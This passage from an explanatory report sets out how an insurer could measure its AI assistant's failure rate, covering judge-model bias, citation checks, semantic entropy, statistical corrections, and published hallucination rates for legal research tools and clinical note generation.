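*Entailment classifiers* are better suited to the task. These are usually small models trained to decide whether one text follows from another, and they need little enough compute to run on every answer. The main alternative is a *judge prompt*, which instructs a general-purpose language model to decide whether a claim follows from a passage. Metropolitansky and Larson tried both when checking whether extracted claims followed from their source text. On 80 claims they had labelled themselves, the classifier's verdicts differed from their labels on 32 in one configuration and 12 in another, while the judge prompt's verdicts differed on 5. The gap is large, although the sample is small and they developed the prompt after seeing the classifier's faults.

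*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), from Google, set out the original design of the FACTS Grounding benchmark. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), a request that calls for a long response, and an instruction to use only the document. A response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. Judge models also mark evasive responses as failures, such as answering a request for the reasons with "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue".

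Version 2 uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges and averages their scores. In the results published in December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74 per cent, ahead of GPT-5 at 70 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro at 69 per cent, while o3 scored 36 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

The judges are the weak point. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives their precision and recall on 320 responses that people had also rated, and those figures imply the following counts:

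| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded responses caught, of 68 | 33 | 46 |
| Grounded responses wrongly failed, of 252 | 42 | 69 |
| Agreement with human raters | 76% | 72% |

A judge that passed every response would have agreed with the human raters 79 per cent of the time without catching a single failure. If these error rates carried over to the leaderboard, a model that never departed from the document would score about 78 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74 per cent may therefore be close to the highest score possible with these judges, and the remaining 26 per cent is not a hallucination rate.

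For its leaderboard, the company Vectara has had models summarise a private set of articles since 2023. Its classifier, HHEM, scores each summary between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, lists rates taken from the leaderboard in May 2026, including 9.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

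Keeping the articles private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it stops outsiders from checking the verdicts. A single classifier is used for every case, so a gap of one or two points could reflect the classifier's biases as much as the models' behavior. Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe the leaderboard in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* and cite limitations in current detectors as the motivation for further work. Vectara also sells a commercial version of HHEM, so it benefits when buyers worry about hallucination and when they accept HHEM as the way to measure it.

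Neither benchmark tests retrieval, because the model is given the right document in both. An answer that faithfully reports last year's policy will also pass a groundedness metric, so the insurer still needs to check answers against the policy in force.

### Citations

The insurer's condition on citations covers invented and irrelevant clauses, but a claim can also have no citation. Suppose an answer makes 10 claims, and 8 of them have one citation each. One citation is to a clause that does not exist, 2 are to real clauses that do not support the claim, and 5 are sound.

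| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: does the cited source exist? | 7 of 8 citations | 87.5% |
| Support: does the source back up the claim? | 5 of 8 citations | 62.5% |
| Coverage: what share of claims has a supporting source? | 5 of 10 claims | 50% |

A program can check existence by looking up the clause number. Support requires the same judgement as groundedness, but against only the cited clause. Coverage matters because the assistant could score 100 per cent on the other two measures by citing a source for one safe claim and none for nine others. It could also score 100 per cent on all three by citing the entire policy after every accurate sentence, so the insurer should count a citation only if it names a clause.

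Min and colleagues found little correlation between PerplexityAI's citations and whether its statements were factual. A source can also support the words of a claim while being about something else. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a system that extracts "Miller has been described as an architect" from a sentence about Stephen Miller, an architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and then finds a page about a John Miller who designs buildings. The system would count the claim as supported, but the citation would mislead anyone who followed it.

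### Detection without a reference

Sometimes there is nothing to check an answer against, or no time to do it before the customer reads it. One option is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and see whether its answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, developed the best-known version. They sample ten answers and put two in the same cluster if each one entails the other, so that differences of wording do not count as disagreement. They then calculate the entropy of the clusters, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

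semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is the share of answers in each cluster. (This is the simpler of their two versions. The other also uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its words.)

Suppose a customer asks about the excess, and of ten sampled answers 6 say $500, 3 say $250 and 1 says $750. The entropy is

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. The insurer could hold back the answer whenever the entropy is above a chosen threshold and send the question to a person.

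The entropy would also be 0 if the assistant said $250 all ten times and the policy said $500. Semantic entropy measures disagreement, and a model that has learned something false, or keeps retrieving the same outdated document, does not disagree with itself. Farquhar and colleagues are explicit about this. They aim to detect only errors that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, which they call "confabulations". (Kim and colleagues, confusingly, use the same word for errors that persist however one rewords the question.)

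These detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats each new wording as a new answer.

Those were models from 2023, and later results are worse. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested 13 detection methods at the bank BNY. On GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 on seven sets of questions, so on several it was no better than guessing. The main reason was that the model repeated the same errors across its sampled answers. Depending on the question set, all the sampled answers fell into one cluster for between 39 and 99 per cent of the questions that produced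 hallucinations, which makes the entropy 0.

The clustering may be partly responsible. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings instead of by entailment, and answers with different figures can easily have similar embeddings. On their set of financial summaries, the standard method scored 0.49, while a variant that used the same similarities without assigning answers to clusters scored 0.75.

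Combining several signals, including the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, helped. The best method for each question set scored between 0.67 and 0.81 on GPT-5.4, but no method was best on every set, and the insurer could not know in advance which to choose. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) found a similar spread for semantic entropy on a small Llama model, from 0.50 to 0.75. It recommends checking answers against external evidence to catch errors that are confident and consistent.

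The insurer's policy documents contain that evidence, so it should use semantic entropy only to decide which answers a person checks first. The share of answers above an entropy threshold is not a failure rate, because it includes correct answers that varied between samples and leaves out wrong answers that stayed the same.

### Metrics for the insurer's five conditions

Whichever metric it uses, the insurer must combine the verdicts on individual claims into one verdict on the whole answer. *CREDENCE* has a suitable rule for compound claims. The whole fails if any part is contradicted, is undecided if no part is contradicted but at least one is undecided, and otherwise passes. Averaging would be wrong here because an answer with 19 correct claims and a false coverage limit would score 95 per cent.

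| The answer fails if it … | Metric | What to check against | What the metric can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. misstates a limit, excess or exclusion | Share of answers with at least one contradicted claim about cover | The customer's policy on the day of the question | Claims that lost their context in splitting, such as a limit with no type of damage attached |
| 2. cites a missing or irrelevant clause | Share of answers with at least one citation that fails on existence or support | The text of the cited clause | Claims with no citation, unless the insurer also reports coverage |
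| 3. gives a false law, deadline, procedure or contact detail | Share of answers with at least one false claim of this kind | Current law and the insurer's records | Errors in the records themselves |
| 4. leaves out a condition that could reverse the answer | Share of answers that omit at least one essential fact | A claims handler's list for each type of question | Exclusions that the handler forgot to list |
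| 5. contradicts an earlier answer without correcting it | Share of answers that an entailment classifier or judge model marks as contradicting an earlier one | The conversation so far | Contradictions that depend on policy wording outside the conversation |

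## Grading the outputs and stating how certain the rate is

The insurer has five failure conditions and a metric for each, but it can't afford to have claims handlers check all 10,000 answers a month. It has to choose which answers to grade, decide who or what grades them, and work out how far the resulting rate could be from the true one.

### Drawing the test set

The simplest test set is a random sample of last month's questions, with the answers customers received. Misspelt questions and questions that omit the policy type then appear about as often as in ordinary use. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten national and EU bodies, also advises making tests of a customer-facing application resemble real use.

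A random sample is inefficient for rare, costly failures. Only 500 of the 10,000 questions are about coverage, so a random sample of 600 would contain about 30 of them. The insurer could instead draw 300 coverage questions and 300 others. Suppose 12 of the coverage answers fail (4 per cent) and 3 of the others do (1 per cent). Pooling them gives 15 failures in 600, or 2.5 per cent, which is too high because coverage questions make up half of the sample but only a twentieth of the traffic. Weighting each group by its share of the traffic gives

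0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.15%

This design makes the coverage rate about three times as precise as a random sample of 600 would. The overall rate is somewhat less precise, because only 300 answers represent the other 95 per cent of the traffic.

The insurer has to sort the questions before it draws them, but the sorting doesn't have to be perfect. If some coverage questions end up in the other group, the draw from that group will include its share of them, so the overall estimate remains valid.

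Staff can also write questions about rare situations, such as a pipe that bursts while the owner is in hospital for six weeks. These questions are good for finding weaknesses, but nobody knows how often customers would ask them, so the insurer can't weight them and should report their results separately.

### Keeping the questions unseen

The network's guidance recommends keeping the questions or the answers private, so that models can't train on them. The insurer's own engineers are a more likely problem, because they will adjust the assistant's instructions until it passes whatever questions they can see. The engineers need a separate set of questions to work with, and the insurer needs a fresh sample each month to measure the official rate.

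NIST now offers a version of this for models in general. In July 2026, it published the road map for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data their developers cannot see (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit a private dataset and a task, and model providers submit models for NIST to run on that data. NIST plans to publish each score with a measure of its uncertainty.

AITE began with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and events in video, and language tasks should follow. NIST also warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, so even a good score on a language task would be weak evidence of how a model handles the insurer's policies.

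### Intervals and sample size

Suppose claims handlers grade a random sample of 600 answers and find 12 serious failures, a rate of 2 per cent. A different 600 might have contained 8 or 17. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, about 95 per cent of such ranges would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small rates:

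[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96. For 12 failures in 600 answers, the interval runs from 1.15 to 3.46 per cent. In a month of 10,000 answers, that is between 115 and 346 serious failures.

| Answers graded | Serious failures | Observed rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2% | 0.55% to 7.00% |
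| 600 | 12 | 2% | 1.15% to 3.46% |
| 2,400 | 48 | 2% | 1.51% to 2.64% |

Quadrupling the sample from 600 to 2,400 roughly halves the width of the interval, so precision gets expensive quickly.

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval from 0 to 0 when the sample contains no failures, as if the sample proved that the assistant never fails. If the true rate were 1 per cent, a sample of 300 answers would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing no failures. As a rule of thumb, n answers with no failures rule out rates above about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence, so the insurer would need about 3,000 such answers to rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent.

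These intervals account only for sampling error. If the handlers all overlook the same exclusion, a larger sample will give a narrower interval around the wrong rate.

### Experts, non-experts and judge models

The cost of a precise failure rate depends on who grades the answers. In the invented figures below, people grade ten answers an hour, and a claims handler costs $40 an hour and a non-expert $20. The judge model reads 4,000 tokens per answer at $5 per million, the highest price among the 21 judge models tested in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). At the lowest price, $0.15 per million, grading all 10,000 answers would cost $6.

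| Grader | Cost per answer | Cost of 10,000 answers | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | $4 | $40,000 | Overlooks a clause when tired or rushed |
| Non-expert | $2 | $20,000 | Doesn't know which exclusions matter |
| Judge model | $0.02 | $200 | Makes the same mistake on thousands of answers |

Non-experts are adequate for narrow checks, such as whether clause 21 exists and is about theft. They are much less useful for grading the condition on omissions, because the grader has to know what the answer should have contained.

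The insurer checks all other verdicts against reference labels supplied by claims handlers. Errors in those labels can make a judge model look better than it is. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that uncertain labels can make a machine look as good as a human. If two handlers often disagree, a judge that disagrees with both of them just as often can seem as reliable as a handler, even if its errors are much worse. The insurer should therefore settle the handlers' disagreements before it tests the judge.

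### Bias in judge models

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts from their 21 judges, mostly by showing each judge two answers and asking which was better. A judge with no *position bias* would choose the first answer half of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points and Qwen 3 8B by 19. The last two were also consistent, with a reliability above 0.95 when they graded the same pairs again. Getting the same verdict from a judge twice is therefore little evidence that the verdict is right.

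The insurer's judge would grade one answer at a time, so position bias wouldn't arise. If the engineers compare two versions of the assistant side by side, they should show the judge every pair in both orders.

The choice of test material mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. On MT-Bench, which uses people's preferences as reference labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the labels 85 per cent of the time, and its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.51. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, its agreement was 96 per cent and its kappa was 0.84. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The insurer's conditions are closer to JudgeBench, which is encouraging, but the insurer still needs to test its judge on its own answers.

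The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's relative length and the verdict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its judges favored longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored shorter ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and found that padding an answer without changing its meaning swayed them more than changing the order did. The results may differ partly because deliberate padding isolates the effect of length better than a correlation across ordinary answers does. The insurer can run the same test by padding 50 answers that the handlers have already graded and counting how many of the judge's verdicts change.

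Judges may also favour their own output, a bias that *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls particularly concerning. Using a judge from a different developer than the assistant's probably helps, but less than one would hope. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies.

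Using several judges has the same limitation. A panel can average out one judge's quirks, but not a bias that all the judges share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judge models' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with raw length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Adding more judges of that kind would have made the panel's ratings look more certain without removing the bias.

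### Correcting the judge's count

If the insurer knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the total without knowing which verdicts are wrong. It needs two quantities. *Sensitivity* is the share of failed answers that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound answers that it passes. The flagged answers are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

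Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, flags 8 per cent of answers. The estimated failure rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4 per cent. At that rate, 400 of a month's 10,000 answers are failures, and the judge flags 320 of them. It also flags 480 of the 9,600 sound answers, so 60 per cent of its 800 flags are false alarms.

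The uncorrected rate also understates progress. If the engineers halved the true rate from 4 to 2 per cent, the flagged rate would fall only from 8 to 6.5 per cent, because most of the flagged outputs were not failures.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models and tests it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models studied.

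### Uncertainty in the judge's own error rates

The insurer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, a set of answers that both the handlers and the judge have graded. Suppose the set contains 100 failed answers, of which the judge flags 80, and 200 sound ones, of which it passes 190. Those estimates have errors of their own, which carry over into the corrected rate. Its variance is approximately

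[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where f is the flagged rate among n answers, r is the corrected rate, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of failed and sound answers in the calibration set.

With a small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95 per cent interval around the insurer's 4 per cent runs from 0 to about 7.5 per cent, even though the judge graded all 10,000 answers. About 96 per cent of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity. The corrected rate would be 2.7 per cent if specificity were 0.94 and 5.3 per cent if it were 0.96. Handlers should therefore spend most of their calibration time on sound answers. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a best mix of nearly six sound answers for every failed one.

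The divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to whether an answer failed. A small J magnifies every error in the numerator. The insurer's judge has a J of 0.75, while the two judges on Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark had values of about 0.32 and 0.40, based on the verdicts described earlier.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing a calibration set for a different model is also risky. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it graded answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 when it graded answers from Gemma 3. One comparison of the two models using a shared calibration set ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. When the insurer replaces the model behind its assistant, the new model may make errors that are harder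 for the judge to detect, so the handlers need to grade a new calibration set.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) skips sensitivity and specificity altogether. The handlers grade a random sample, the judge grades everything, and the insurer uses the sample to find out how far off the judge is on average:

estimated rate = judge's rate on the rest + (handlers' rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

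Suppose the handlers fail 27 of 600 sampled answers (4.5 per cent) and the judge flags 51 of the same 600 (8.5 per cent). The judge's rate is 4 points too high on this sample. The judge flags 8 per cent of the other 9,400 answers, and subtracting the 4 points gives an estimated failure rate of 4 per cent.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimated rate = handlers' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample)

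Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With the judge's error rates above, a λ of about 0.37 minimises the variance and gives an estimate of 4.3 per cent.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and that PPI++ does as well as any method can when the labels are pass or fail. Their variance formulas give the following margins for the insurer if the true rate is 4 per cent and the handlers grade 600 random answers.

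| Method | Approximate 95 per cent margin |
|---|---|
| Handlers' grades alone | ± 1.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ± 2.5 points |
| PPI | ± 1.9 points |
| PPI++ | ± 1.3 points |

Two of the three methods that use the judge do worse than ignoring it. Failures are rare, so even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate adds more noise than the judge's 9,400 extra verdicts remove. The third method, PPI++, helps modestly, about as much as having the handlers grade 830 answers instead of 600.

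Lee and colleagues found the same problem in practice. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat human grading alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Rare failures require a more accurate judge. By their formula, if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be about 98 per cent before it helps to measure a 2 per cent failure rate.

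The older correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, can still give the right rate when the failure rate has changed since calibration. PPI assumes that the handlers' sample comes from the same traffic as the rest. Suppose the insurer reuses calibration data from a month with a 4 per cent failure rate, and the true rate has since doubled to 8 per cent. The judge would now flag 11 per cent. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct rate, (0.11 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 8 per cent. PPI would still subtract 4 points and report 7 per cent, and PPI++ would report about 5. Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction for this reason.

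But it gives the right answer only if the judge's error rates haven't changed, and that assumption fails badly in Fiedler's biology example. The insurer can avoid the choice by having its handlers grade a new random sample every month and using PPI++.

### Repeated runs and related questions

The assistant may answer the same question differently each time, so before a release the engineers might run a fixed set of 200 questions five times each. That produces 1,000 outputs, but they don't carry as much information as answers to 1,000 different questions, because a question that fails once is likely to fail again. The effective number of outputs is

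N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of outputs, k is the number of runs per question and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same question. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 outputs carry the information of 1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 333. If the insurer used the ordinary formula for 1,000 answers, its interval would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.7.

Extra runs of the same questions soon add little. Ten runs per question would raise the effective number to only 364, and it could never exceed 400, however many runs were added. If the aim is to estimate the overall rate, new questions are a better use of the handlers' time.

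Live traffic has clusters too. One customer may ask six questions about the same policy, and one outdated document may cause errors in 30 answers in a week. Sampling at most one answer from each conversation is a simple precaution. For repeated runs, Indeed's *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends resampling the inputs. In the insurer's case, a computer would draw 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping each question's five outputs together, and then recalculate the rate. After a few thousand such draws, the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the rates is the confidence interval.

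Repeated runs can also show how erratic the assistant is, and a handful may be enough. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a statistical model to how success rates vary between tasks. Its estimates from five runs per task closely tracked a reference based on 80.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

A test score can describe performance on the questions in the test or on the wider population of questions they came from. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published by NIST as NIST AI 800-3) calls these *benchmark accuracy* and *generalised accuracy*. The two measures need different uncertainty intervals, and evaluators often don't say which one they are reporting.

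Suppose 10 per cent of the 1,000 outputs above are failures. The margin on that rate is about 1.3 points for those 200 questions, since the only uncertainty is how the assistant would answer them on another run. It grows to about 3.2 points for all the similar questions customers might ask, because a different 200 questions could have been easier or harder. The insurer wants the second figure, since next month's customers will ask other questions.

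Keller and colleagues recommend *generalised linear mixed models* for estimating generalised accuracy. In its simplest form, such a model is

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = a + dᵢ

where pᵢ is the chance of a correct answer to question i, a is the AI system's general ability, and dᵢ is how much easier question i is than average. The model treats the dᵢ as random draws, usually from a bell curve, and so uses the answers to all the questions to learn how much questions vary. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a similar model, with a random term for each prompt, to handle repeated runs.

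Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. Mixed models gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to simple averages, but often with narrower intervals. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, adds that some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. One model may be better on the test questions, but the evidence may be too weak to say that it would be better on similar ones.

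Mixed models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and spotting logical fallacies. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently, and the questions differed more in difficulty. On the fallacy task, more of the variation came from models changing their answers to the same question. On GPQA-Diamond, question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so the insurer should be wary of letting staff guess which questions are hard for its assistant.

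The extra precision comes from extra assumptions. If the assistant fails 2 per cent of the time, a set of 200 questions may contain only a few that it ever fails, probably too few to check whether a bell curve fits. Resampling whole questions is safer at such a low failure rate, although it also becomes unreliable when the assistant fails only a few questions.

### NIST's draft practices and the case for repeated runs

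NIST has also drafted more general advice on testing, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST does not seem to have published a final version. The international network's guidance, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) dates to July, still links to the January draft. NIST has since drafted separate advice on another kind of test, and its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released on 24 November, asks for comments on that draft.

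The practices in NIST AI 800-2 fall into three groups:

- *Objectives and benchmarks.* Evaluators define what they want to measure and choose benchmarks that measure it. High-stakes assessments may look at worst-case behaviour instead of the average.
- *Running the test.* They design a protocol that allows fair comparisons and reflects real use at a reasonable cost. They also track results and look for bugs in the test itself.
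- *Analysis and reporting.* They quantify uncertainty from both the choice of questions and the randomness of the outputs, share details and data, and qualify their claims.

The draft concerns automated benchmarks and mainly addresses what models can do, so the insurer would have to adapt it. The network's guidance also warns that once evaluators decide to automate grading, they tend to drift towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. If the insurer used a judge model, this drift would mean counting invented clauses and neglecting missing exclusions.

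Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It recommends making repeated runs a basic requirement, because two systems with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Suppose two versions of the assistant each fail 100 of the 1,000 outputs in the insurer's test. Version A fails the same 20 questions on all five runs, while version B fails 100 different questions once each. The engineers can repair version A's 20 answers or send those questions to a person. Version B could fail on half of the questions, and nobody can predict when.

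The researchers base their case on tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs per task. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary. They tested AI agents carrying out tasks, which have more chances to go wrong than an assistant answering a question, and newer models may be more consistent. However, the most common violations in a simulated customer service test were wrong charges and refunds, which are close to the insurer's business. The researchers found these errors by reading full transcripts and would have missed them in the final scores.

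The recommendation to repeat runs is compatible with the advice to prefer new questions, because the two serve different purposes. The insurer can estimate its failure rate from 600 different customer questions, each answered once, and run a smaller set five times to see whether the failures recur. It could then report: "Claims handlers found serious failures in 2 per cent of 600 randomly chosen answers from October (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 3.46 per cent)." It should give the results of the repeated runs in a separate sentence, with the number of questions and runs.

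## Error rates reported in law, medicine and news

The insurer's managers will want to know whether a failure rate of 2 per cent is good, and the obvious comparison is with published error rates for other AI systems. These range from below 2 per cent to 90 per cent. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as a failure and which total they divided by.

### Legal research tools

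Legal publishers sell AI tools that search a database of cases and statutes and write answers from the results. Some publishers advertised these tools as avoiding hallucination or being free of it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 questions to three of them: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

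The team registered its 202 questions before running them, so it could not search for ones that produced bad answers. Eighty were general questions of law, 70 were about rules that had changed or that vary between courts, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

Magesh and colleagues labeled an answer *incorrect* if it contained any false information, such as a claim that the United States has no right to same-sex marriage. They labeled a correct answer *misgrounded* if it cited a source that didn't support it. For example, an answer might rightly say that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They counted both incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations. Refusals and correct answers that cited nothing for their key claims went into a separate category, *incomplete*.

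| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about one question in six. But Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer to fewer than four questions in ten, and nearly half of those answers were wrong or misgrounded.

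Westlaw's tool produced the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Length can't fully explain the error rates, though, because Ask Practical Law AI produced the shortest answers of the three.

A quick check would have missed many of the errors. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61 per cent of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, while poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's, so the two tools would need different fixes.

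Legal experts on the team graded the answers by hand. A fourth evaluator, working only from the written criteria, regraded 48 of them and agreed with the first verdict 85 per cent of the time (kappa 0.77). With 202 questions, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the error rate are about 12 to 23 per cent for Lexis+ AI and 27 to 40 per cent for Westlaw's tool, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

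### The vendors' response

The first version of the study, in May 2024, left out Westlaw's tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. A company spokesperson told Law360, in *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for work it was not intended to do. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the researchers had quoted an executive's claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations without saying that he meant the tool they had not tested. Both criticisms were fair. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two tools tested.

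Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, replied that internal testing showed about 90 per cent accuracy "based on how our customers use it" (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024). Accuracy in the Stanford study was 42 per cent. Counting incomplete answers as accurate would raise that figure to 67 per cent. If Thomson Reuters counted them that way, the remaining gap of about 23 points would have to come from differences in the questions or the grading.

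Different questions could account for much of that. Magesh and colleagues chose challenging questions, and they say their rate is not an unbiased estimate of the rate in ordinary legal work. They were testing the vendors' claim that searching a database had solved hallucination, and errors on hard questions are enough to disprove it.

LexisNexis took a narrower position in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, promising "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucination. If that means only that each link leads to a real document, the promise amounts to the existence check from the citation metrics. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would pass that check.

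Dahn (2024) later complained in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that the debate had ignored how much harm errors do. The study is open to that objection because it counts a misattributed opinion the same as a reversed ruling.

The tests ran between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the team tested the first. The 2025 publication repeats the 2024 rates, which are good evidence about the products available that spring but don't reliably show how the tools lawyers can buy now perform.

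### Clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, did grade errors by potential harm. They had GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of mock consultations in primary care, and recruited 50 doctors to check the results sentence by sentence. They used two failure conditions, each with its own denominator:

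- A *hallucination* is a sentence in the note that nothing in the transcript supports. The doctors found 191 in 12,999 note sentences, or 1.47 per cent.
- An *omission* is a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note leaves out. They found 1,712 in 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45 per cent.

Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was *major* if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. 84 of the hallucinations (44 per cent) and 286 of the omissions (17 per cent) were major. Some of the worst hallucinations were negations, in which the note contradicted what the doctor or patient had said.

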